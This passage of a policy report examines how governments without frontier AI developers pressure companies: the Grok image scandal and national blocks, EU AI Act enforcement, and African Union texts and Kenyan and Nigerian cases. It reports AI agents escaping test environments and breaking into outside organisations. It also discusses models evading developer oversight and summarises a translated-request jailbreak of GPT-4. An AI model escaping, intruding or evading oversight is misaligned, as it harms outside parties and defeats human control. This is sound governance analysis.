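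Britain's threat was also larger, because Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the site. The Southeast Asian governments had blocked only the chatbot, in countries where each user brings in relatively little money. Apple and Google could have hurt X and Grok everywhere by removing them from their app stores, but they left both available.

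Indonesia and Malaysia therefore probably deserve a small share of the credit for the worldwide changes. They showed that a government would carry out a threat that others were still discussing, and the fix was a small enough burden that a modest threat could matter. The Philippine block came too late to affect the changes of 14 January. The three governments can claim more credit for the commitments they received from X and xAI, which the companies probably would not have made without the blocks.

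Canada and the members of the European Union also host no frontier developer, and Britain hosts only the American-owned Google DeepMind, so much of the pressure came from outside the United States and China. But each government investigated separately and asked for different things, which let the company negotiate with them one at a time. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, according to its press release *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had not reached a decision when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* on 3 December.

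Legal pressure inside the United States has outlasted the blocks. In May SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some over Grok, InternetUA reports. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had sued SpaceX over the images by 23 November, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). Virginia alleges that the company saw weak safeguards as a chance for profit. X replied that it had acted promptly and that Grok's protections are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026).

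### Why this harm was easy to act on

Officials needed no special expertise to establish the facts. @Grok posted the pictures in public, victims could recognise themselves, and reporters could check on a phone whether a safeguard worked. Many of the images were already illegal. Malaysia could rely on its communications law and the Philippines on its cybercrime rules, so neither had to pass an AI law first. No government was prepared to defend the images, and X's own rules banned them.

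xAI could also fix the problem without losing much business, by refusing one kind of request and continuing to sell Grok's other functions. The blocks did little harm to citizens of the countries that imposed them, because people who lost access for a few weeks could use other chatbots.

Even with these advantages, governments acted only after Grok had produced an enormous number of images, and the filters they obtained still let some through. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve against more disputed harms if they cannot enforce the law in this case. She is writing about disinformation and addictive design, but enforcement is even harder for the most serious risks of frontier models.

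If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn which model the attacker used, and the attacker may be in a country that has not blocked any models. Skilled testers have to establish whether a model can do this, ideally before release, and most governments have few of them. The same knowledge of software flaws helps defenders, so banning the ability would do much more harm than banning the undressing of people in images. A filter that stops half of all attempts gives poor protection because one successful attack can shut down a hospital.

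Loss of control would be even harder to address by blocking a chatbot. A model that evades its developer's oversight might do so inside the company's own data centres, before any customer has used it. Indonesia's government could block the public service without affecting that model. Governments would also have to act on test results and forecasts, because if they waited for victims, as they did with Grok, the damage might already be irreversible.

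## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The governments that confronted xAI over Grok each dealt with the company alone, but the European Union can act for 27 countries and about 450 million people at once. It hosts no frontier developer, and its AI Act covers general-purpose models. The Act is therefore the strongest available test of whether market access can change how American and Chinese companies build their models.

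Unlike most coalitions, the Union also cannot lose a member to a developer's offer of a data centre, because the Act applies directly in every member state and the European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the rules on models centrally. Members can still weaken a rule before it becomes law. In November 2023 France and Germany, which wanted to protect their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined Italy in arguing that makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves. They mostly failed, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

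### What the Act requires

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based, must document the model, provide information about it to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Mistral's Large 4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, probably falls between the two thresholds.

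A developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. It does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

These duties take up less than a page of the Act, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that sets out the details. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that adhere to the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for those with systemic risk.

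| Duty in the Act | What the safety chapter adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests for four named dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation), normally with independent outside evaluators |
| Risk reduction | A written framework that defines unacceptable risk in advance, and a promise not to proceed above that level |
| Incident reporting | Deadlines, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
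| Security | Protection of the weights against outside thieves and the company's own staff |

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each new model, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, but each company decides what level is acceptable. An open letter to EU leaders complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urges the Union to build the capacity to check them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

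### Who signed

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission's list of signatories includes none of the leading Chinese developers.

Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act. They have to show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission will find the Act hardest to enforce against Chinese developers of open-weight models, since it cannot recall published weights, and a company that gives its models away probably has less European revenue to lose.

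### What the Commission can enforce

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with yearly sales of $14 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in early 2026, could be fined up to $420 million.

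Losing access to the EU market would hurt developers more. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not yet done so.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and they have to judge the claims of several companies that each release new models every few months.

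### The escaped agents

The first serious case arose before the Union's enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the first break-in from a company blog post.

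The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and made formal demands (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

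The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore doubt the Act covers these incidents. The Commission could reply that a company with models on sale in Europe must manage those models' risks throughout development, and that escapes on this scale suggest poor risk assessment. Its case would be stronger for any model that was already on the European market when it escaped.

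A defeat would mean that the Act mostly doesn't cover escapes during testing. California's law at least requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

### Whether developers changed anything

Published safety frameworks are weak evidence of European influence because most of them came out before the Act's model rules applied. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Two states without a frontier developer of their own obtained this voluntary promise more than a year before the Act's model rules applied, though the leading companies had already published their frameworks.

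xAI is the best candidate for a company that changed its behaviour. In spring 2025 it missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, and on 9 July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. It signed the Code's safety chapter at the end of July. On 20 August it published both a framework and a report on Grok 4. California's legislature did not pass its law, SB 53, until September.

The timing suggests that the Code contributed, though researchers at rival companies had also publicly criticised xAI for the missing report. Four months later, users were making millions of sexualised images with Grok, so the new documents did not guarantee that xAI would be careful.

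In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The account does not establish that OpenAI changed anything. The model reports may contain better evidence, but companies send these to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only in some circumstances. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the summer's incidents. Their answers could be informative if the Commission ever releases them.

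Some companies have delayed or withheld products in Europe, but the model rules do not seem to be the reason. In 2024 Meta kept its image-reading Llama models out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main concern was data protection law, and the AI Act's model rules would not apply for another year. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU waited three months for access. The AI Act is not the obvious cause of that delay either, since American export controls had interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models everywhere that June.

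No frontier developer appears to have withheld a model from Europe because of the duties on systemic risk. Companies evidently prefer meeting those duties to losing European customers. Complying may take little extra work, because the Code mostly describes what the more careful developers were already doing.

### The effect of California's law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, which made Europe's influence harder to isolate. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A framework or model report published in 2026 could therefore be a response to either SB 53 or the EU's rules.

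The differences between the two laws help to separate their effects. California relies mainly on publication, whereas the European Code also contains commitments on outside evaluation and on whether a model is safe enough to release. A company that starts hiring independent testers is therefore more likely to be responding to Europe than one that only publishes more. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations offer another test, because only the European rules on dangerous capabilities cover them. For example, California's law would not explain a decision by Mistral to send regulators a full risk report on Large 4.

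A voluntary White House pact has been a third possible cause since September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the pact, which covers independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta made this safety promise to its own government not long after rejecting Europe's Code.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that the European rules achieve enough beyond SB 53 to justify the effort. He is probably right that they add little to what the public can read. But the AI Act lets officials order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, which SB 53 does not. How much Europe's rules add will depend mostly on whether the Commission is willing to use that power.

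### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for companies' tendency to follow European rules worldwide because meeting one strict standard costs less than making several versions of a product. The usual example is the Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Once companies had changed how they stored data and obtained consent, they had little reason to maintain a weaker system for other countries.

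Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expects AI to be different because compliance is divisible, meaning that a company can follow one market's rules in that market alone. It can sell the same trained model everywhere, with full risk assessments for European customers and minimal disclosures for the rest. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Christoph sees a possible exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model itself, but only if the Union specifies its requirements early enough.

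In the same survey of the debate, Iradukunda (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that signatories would follow the Code everywhere. This is because the Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

The two arguments fit different parts of the Code.

| Measure | Can a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
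| Documents and incident reports for the AI Office | Yes, at little cost |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, as xAI did with some of its limits on Grok |
| Tests before release | Hardly, because the same tests cover the same model everywhere |
| Protection of weights against theft | No, because a copy stolen in Texas is as dangerous as one stolen in Dublin |
| Removal of dangerous material from training data | No, unless the company trains a second model |

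Iradukunda is right that several of the most valuable measures cannot be confined to one market, but this does not show that Europe has changed them. Since each signatory sets its own limit for acceptable risk, a company can often comply without altering its model, and other markets then get the level of safety it had already chosen. A developer could also release a model in the United States first and in Europe once the paperwork was finished, which would give people outside Europe no extra protection.

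The Commission could make the effect much stronger by setting a minimum standard itself, such as a limit on how much help released models may give with making pathogens. A company would probably meet such a standard worldwide if it had to change how it trains the model, but if a filter were enough, it might apply the filter only in Europe.

A Brussels effect can also occur when other governments copy European law. As of July 2026, no other jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues mapped had adopted the central duty, a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models.

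### The Digital Omnibus and American pressure

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws. The AI part, now law, postpones the rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, are postponed to 2 August 2028. The duties for models with systemic risk remain, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on the original date.

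The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal, and legislators added it after the Grok scandal. It is much more specific than the rules that governments used against xAI in January.

The United States pressed the Union to weaken its digital rules throughout 2025. In February, Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and in April the US mission in Brussels objected to the draft Code in a letter to the Commission. In August, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and chip export limits on countries with digital taxes or regulations. In November, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in European digital rules.

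The Commission published the Code anyway, about two months late. That August, the Union agreed in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but it kept the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

American pressure probably strengthened the case for the delays in the Omnibus without being their main cause. The Omnibus kept the rules on frontier models, which affect American companies most directly. The rules it postponed fall on many European banks, employers and manufacturers, whose own lobbying matters more in Brussels. In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were also late.

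Such pressure may have more influence on enforcement. Leicht predicts that a developer will enlist the US government whenever a European requirement becomes truly burdensome. The nearest precedent is the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Within weeks, the US government threatened to restrict European service companies, naming Mistral among others, and barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the digital rules, from entering the United States. The Commission did not withdraw the fine, but officials now know how the US might retaliate against a larger one.

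*The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), they worried that tighter rules would hurt the Union economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Since then, the Democrats have won both houses of Congress, and the Union is again seeking a global agreement on AI. But Trump's administration will run American trade policy until January 2029, so the Commission will have to decide the OpenAI and Anthropic cases under the threat of retaliation.

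## African Union AI initiatives

Unlike the European Commission, the 55-member African Union (AU) cannot order a developer to withdraw a model. It leaves the regulation of companies to national law. African governments have agreed three main continental texts on AI since 2024. In these they seek investment, technology and computing power from abroad, and ask very little of foreign developers on safety. National courts and regulators have put much more pressure on technology companies in Africa, using employment, consumer and data protection laws.

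### What the three texts ask of foreign developers

The African Union's Executive Council, made up mostly of foreign ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. Nearly all the strategy's recommendations are for the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, or for member governments. Companies are only invited to invest, work with African innovators, and help build African datasets and computing capacity.

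The African Union's AI strategy recommends an independent AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups "seeking to develop novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. Read literally, this covers frontier models, so OpenAI would apply to the board before building its next one. But the strategy doesn't specify who must apply, whether the board could refuse, or what would happen to a group that ignored it. The proposal may have been intended for researchers in Africa. No such board appears to exist, although the strategy's first phase, which was meant to create the governance frameworks, runs only to the end of 2026.

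Ministers and officials signed the second text in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. The copy in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states, while Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* counts 49. The states missing from the longer list include Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was then fighting Rwandan-backed rebels. The signatories promised training, shared data, regional data centres and a $60 billion fund.

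Nothing in the declaration is addressed to foreign developers, but they could lose business because the signatories promised an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. However, a ministry that prefers African suppliers gives an American company no reason to test its models more carefully, since better testing would not win back the contract.

The most demanding text is the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) of 16 April. The council has 15 members and is the AU's main decision-making body on conflict. It stressed the importance of industrial policies that promote local data storage, technology transfer and "disclosure of source code", but did not require governments to adopt them. All AU members agree under the council's founding protocol to carry out its decisions, but each government would have to turn these policies into law before a company had to comply.

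| Text | Legal force | Money | Deadlines | Request to foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental strategy, 2024 | Not binding | No total | 2025–2030, with a review in 2027 | Invest and share expertise; possibly submit large systems to an ethics board |
| Kigali declaration, 2025 | Not binding | $60 billion fund promised | None | None |
| Council communiqué, 2026 | Creates no duties for companies | Asks the Commission to speed up an African AI fund | None | Source code, technology transfer and local data storage, if governments legislate |

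The money promised in Kigali has been slow to arrive. A year after the promise, the council was still asking the Commission to set up an African AI fund. Even $60 billion would equal only about a month of five American companies' 2026 spending on equipment and buildings.

African governments also lack an agreed negotiating position. In 2019 their communications ministers asked for a working group to study a common African stance on AI. In 2026 the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to finish a common position covering peace, security, democracy and development. None appears to have been published since. The AU's most recent call was for governments to include AI threats and online abuse of women in their national plans on women, peace and security (Whitehead, 2026, *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women*).

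Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcome the April communiqué as more sober than the council's first discussion of AI in 2024. They also warn that different parts of the AU are running separate initiatives, and call for a single framework. A developer that wanted to know what Africa expects of it would currently have to consult several documents, and would find no test to pass or office to report to.

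### Development, languages and dependence

The governments behind these texts mainly want AI to make their countries richer. The strategy concentrates on farming, health, education and climate adaptation, and lists the obstacles as scarce data, too few specialists, limited internet access and a lack of powerful computers. It cites an estimate that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, which it equates with 6% of the continent's GDP, but elsewhere it puts GDP at about $3.4 trillion, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Still, even a modest gain would matter a great deal to governments that cannot yet supply all their citizens with electricity.

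Safety comes second in the strategy, which mostly treats it as security against intruders and data breaches, a different meaning from the one common among frontier researchers. The strategy also lists disinformation, cyberattacks, illegal surveillance and threats to critical infrastructure as risks, drawing on a British government paper about generative AI. It recommends that the AU Commission lead Africa's participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

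That one phrase is not a policy, but the strategy also proposes some of the institutions that could develop one. It calls for a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, an annual conference and African-led research on long-term risks. Outside the AU, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that publishes an index of responsible AI, has an African hub on AI safety, peace and security. It has also worked on a paper about an African safety agenda.

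The concern about African languages overlaps with frontier safety more than the AU texts suggest. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with 520 harmful requests that it almost always refused in English. They translated the requests with Google Translate, sent them to the model, and translated the answers back. In Zulu, GPT-4 gave harmful help with 53% of them. Its safety training had been mostly in English and carried over poorly to languages with little training data.

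The 53% figure is out of date because GPT-4 is several generations old and newer models handle African languages much better. The experiment still shows why developers should test safeguards in more than a few widely spoken languages. An attacker did not need to know any Zulu, so the weakness endangered people everywhere. An African demand for safety tests in Zulu, Hausa and Amharic would protect people far beyond Africa, since a developer would have little reason to limit the fix to African users. None of the three texts includes this demand. The strategy and the communiqué support African languages to promote inclusion and culture, and the Kigali declaration does not mention African languages.

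The Peace and Security Council's call for source code disclosure could work against frontier safety. The Council wants disclosure "to ensure digital catchup", so local companies would need to be able to use what they received. For a frontier model, that would spread its dangerous abilities along with the useful ones. The European Code of Practice calls for nearly the opposite, that developers protect model weights from theft. A regulator could instead inspect the code and weights in confidence to check whether the safeguards were sound.

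African companies can already download Chinese models that are a few months behind the best American ones, which makes a disclosure rule less urgent and Africa less dependent on any one supplier. The fear of dependence is realistic, since Washington ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. But a government that responds by building its services on open-weight models has less reason to support strict rules on their release.

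African governments could also make demands of developers about training data, because companies use African texts, music and images and may do so without permission or payment. CIPIT (2026), a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, found that most African AI strategies do not settle how this material may be used or who owns what models produce. It argues that the strategies can shape later laws even though they are not binding. That is plausible, but a strategy that takes no position on training data gives legislators little guidance on it.

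The council endorsed meaningful human control in its communiqué, but Dersso and Habu wanted more attention to autonomous weapons, since drones have become a preferred weapon in several African wars. In Freetown in 2024, West African states had already called for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### Bills in Kenya and Nigeria and South Africa's withdrawn policy

Only national law could make any of this compulsory for a company. Kenya came closest in 2026. iAfrica (2026) reported that on 6 February the country's High Court issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. On 19 February the Senate published a bill sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu. It would regulate AI and create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill,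 2026* (2026).

The bill sorts AI systems into four risk levels, as the European Union does, and bans those in the top level, which pose severe threats to health, safety, rights or society. Providers and users of high-risk systems would have to assess risks and effects on human rights, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine* reports that providers would also have to keep records of data inputs and outputs for five years and label media made with AI.

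A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, so the duties could in principle apply to a foreign company, but it is less clear that they would cover a general-purpose model. The definition of "high-risk" quoted in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a commentary by the Kenyan law firm Oraro, leaves later regulations to specify which systems qualify. A commissioner could use those regulations to include models that help with cyberattacks, or to limit the category to uses such as credit scoring.

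The bill's penalties would hardly worry a frontier developer. A fine of 5 million shillings is about $39,000, which Anthropic earned in roughly a minute and a half at its early 2026 rate. Offenders could also go to prison, but that threat falls mainly on people in Kenya, so local start-up founders would have far more to fear from the bill than executives at American AI labs.

In October, a Senate committee rejected Kenya's AI bill because its penalties and compliance rules could stifle innovation in the country (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). By 4 December, the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The bill has not formally failed, but it is unlikely to become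 law in its present form.

Nigeria's draft law would go further by requiring licences, impact assessments and transparency measures for high-risk systems, according to Tech In Africa. Press reports in January 2026 put the maximum fine at 10 million naira, about $7,000, or 2% of a provider's annual revenue in Nigeria. A percentage works better than Kenya's fixed sum because the fine rises with revenue, though most developers probably earn little in Nigeria so far. Supporters had hoped to pass the bill by the end of March, but it had not passed by April, according to The Daily African Lens (2026), and nothing suggests that it has since.

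In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy it had published for comment, after readers found academic and legal references in it that an AI tool had made up (iAfrica, 2026). The policy would not have bound companies by itself, but the withdrawal delayed policymaking in the continent's most developed economy and embarrassed a government that wanted to lead on AI policy.

None of these three countries currently has an AI law that it could enforce against a foreign developer. Limited capacity is one reason. African countries average 21.79 out of 100 on the Global Index on Responsible AI, against 35 for the world, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*. The Kenyan committee's reasons show that legislators also feared harming domestic companies, a concern that hiring more regulators would not resolve.

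### Kenyan courts and Meta

African authorities have been bolder in using existing laws. The best-known cases concern Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains AI models just behind the frontier.

Daniel Motaung, a South African, reviewed violent Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama. In 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over working conditions and his dismissal, which followed an attempt to form a union. Meta replied that it had no office in Kenya and had never employed him. In February 2023 the employment court refused to remove Meta from the case. About 185 other moderators sued soon afterwards, after losing their jobs, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases against Meta could go ahead.

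The third case is closer to a dispute about AI because it concerns a product's design. Abrham Meareg's father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was shot dead in 2021 after Facebook posts identified and threatened him. Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi, together with a former Amnesty International researcher and a Kenyan rights group. They argue that Facebook's ranking algorithm spread incitement during Ethiopia's civil war, and they want a compensation fund of well over $1 billion and an order to change the algorithm. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case, even though the killing happened in Ethiopia and Meta is an American company.

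These rulings matter for AI because a frontier developer would make the same objection, that it has no office in Kenya. But they settle only where a claimant may sue. None of the three cases appears to have reached a final judgment, and the court took more than two years to decide that it could hear the Ethiopian case. If Meta loses and refuses to pay, the claimants may have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

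OpenAI has also had safety work done in Kenya. In 2021 it hired Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, and it used the labels to build a safety filter for ChatGPT. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that the workers took home less than $2 an hour. Kenyan courts have clear authority over where this work was done, and some of the workers later asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

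A company can respond to lawsuits by moving the work. After the Kenyan lawsuits, a Meta contractor set up content moderation in Ghana, where workers soon complained of similar harm. Kenya's government also wants the jobs, and in December 2024 President William Ruto told business leaders that the law was changing so that outsourcing companies would no longer face such cases. A government can thus weaken the leverage its own courts have created.

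Kenya has had more success ordering a company to delete data. In May 2025 the High Court found that Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had unlawfully scanned Kenyans' irises in return for digital tokens. The court gave Worldcoin seven days to delete the data. The order covered only data collected in Kenya, so Worldcoin could comply without changing anything elsewhere.

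### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

Nigeria has imposed much larger penalties than Kenya's bill would allow. Its competition and consumer regulator began investigating WhatsApp's privacy policy in 2021 and concluded that Meta had given Nigerians less control over their data than it gave users elsewhere. Two other regulators brought their own cases.

| Nigerian regulator | Penalty | Subject | Outcome |
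|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and consumer commission | $220 million, July 2024 | WhatsApp's privacy policy and use of personal data | A tribunal upheld it in April 2025 and added $35,000 in costs |
| Advertising council | $37.5 million | Advertisements it had not approved | Meta disputed it |
| Data protection commission | $32.8 million, February 2025 | Targeted advertising without consent | The parties told a court in October 2025 that they were close to settling |

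The penalties total about $290 million, which is roughly 15 hours of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024 but large compared with what the company probably earns in Nigeria. Meta told a court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram there to protect itself from enforcement. It kept both running, which suggests that Nigeria's tens of millions of users are worth more to Meta than this year's profit from them.

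The consumer commission also ordered Meta to let Nigerians decide whether WhatsApp may share their data with its sister companies. It is unclear how far Meta has changed its practice, and it could easily limit any change to Nigerian accounts.

The case is good evidence that Nigerian officials can enforce rules against a wealthy company. They spent 38 months gathering evidence, answered Meta's lawyers and won on appeal. But they were applying familiar rules about consent and equal treatment to a service that most Nigerians with a phone use every day. To judge whether a model could help someone attack a bank or build a pathogen, the commission would need experts it does not have and access that no Nigerian law yet gives it. A frontier developer would also lose much less than Meta by carrying out Meta's threat to leave Nigeria, since it has fewer paying customers there.

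### Regulatory capacity and global influence

The Nairobi organisation Lawyers Hub examined this gap in *Africa–Europe Cooperation on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report written with France's development agency. It launched the report on 12 May 2026, according to TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa’s Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026). The report's central finding is that African regulators have become much stronger without gaining much say over global rules.

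According to iAfrica, about 45 African countries have data protection laws, and 39 have working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015. Yet Africans are mostly absent from the OECD's AI bodies and from the committees that write international technical standards. They also had no part in drafting the EU's AI Act, though African companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe must comply with it, at an estimated initial cost of €193,000 to €330,000.

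Lawyers Hub wants regular talks between African and European regulators, a $200 million fund to train African officials over five years, and a joint research consortium led by Africans. The report's sponsor has an interest in closer ties with Europe, but the diagnosis does not depend on that. The French agency AFD names implementation as the main challenge in *Defining an alternative path for AI governance in the Global South* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* gives a more basic explanation, that influence over rules tends to follow market size and control of infrastructure. On that view, better-trained officials would help African countries apply rules but would not give them much more power to set those rules.

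The counterargument starts with the AU's voting strength in the UN General Assembly. Of its 55 members, all but the Sahrawi Republic have a vote, which gives them 54 votes, or 28% of the total. In 1994, 78 votes were enough to send the question of nuclear weapons to the International Court of Justice, so a bloc of 54 would have needed only 24 more. African states have already acted as a group to obtain Europe's promise to stop sending them hazardous waste and to help win the biosafety protocol's rule requiring consent before import.

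However, Africa's record of common positions is mixed. *PSC Report 185*, from the South African security institute ISS, discusses their successes and contradictions. The best-known is the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, in which African governments demanded two permanent seats on the UN Security Council with full veto rights. They have repeated the demand for 21 years without gaining a permanent seat, because the current permanent members would have to ratify the change. African states did better on climate change. They coordinated in the negotiations that produced a fund for loss and damage in 2022, though rich countries have since promised it much less than poor countries asked for.

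African governments do not always vote together. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, Mali and Niger cast two of the five votes against the resolution. Both had turned to Russia for military support. The United States and China could each offer data centres, cheap models or loans to governments willing to abstain in votes on AI.

Lawyers Hub is therefore right about the present, and African states have hardly used their votes on frontier AI. Those votes can put a subject on the UN's agenda or send a question to a court, but they cannot compel a company in California to act, and they are of little use until governments agree on what to ask for. African negotiators had clear demands on waste (a ban on the trade) and on genetically modified seeds (consent before import). On AI, the Peace and Security Council's most specific request is for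 source code, which developers and their home governments would resist most.

Developers could more easily grant a request linked to Europe's rules. Those that signed the European Code already write a safety report on each new model. African regulators could ask for the same report, plus results from tests in major African languages. This would add little work, so even countries with modest markets might be able to insist on it, and 39 data protection authorities could make the request together. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* suggests building on the AI Act in a similar way, though its proposals concern the use of high-risk systems such as biometric identification.

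### No sign yet of a change by developers

No frontier developer appears to have changed how it trains, tests or releases a model because of an AU text. The closest examples are improvements that African governments already wanted. In June 2024, Google Translate added 110 languages, about a quarter of them African, in its largest expansion for the continent. The AU adopted its AI strategy three weeks later, so the strategy cannot have been the cause. Google had a commercial reason to add the languages, since better translation brings it new users.

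Developers have also made agreements with individual governments. In November 2025, Anthropic, Rwanda's government and the training company ALX announced a plan to bring a study assistant built on Claude to African students. The continental strategy encourages this kind of cooperation, and students may well benefit. But a government that negotiates access on its own is less likely to join its neighbours in threatening to restrict the same company.

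African governments have not made a clear safety request to developers, so they have not really tested whether developers would refuse one. The next scheduled opportunity to make one is the 2027 review of the continental strategy.

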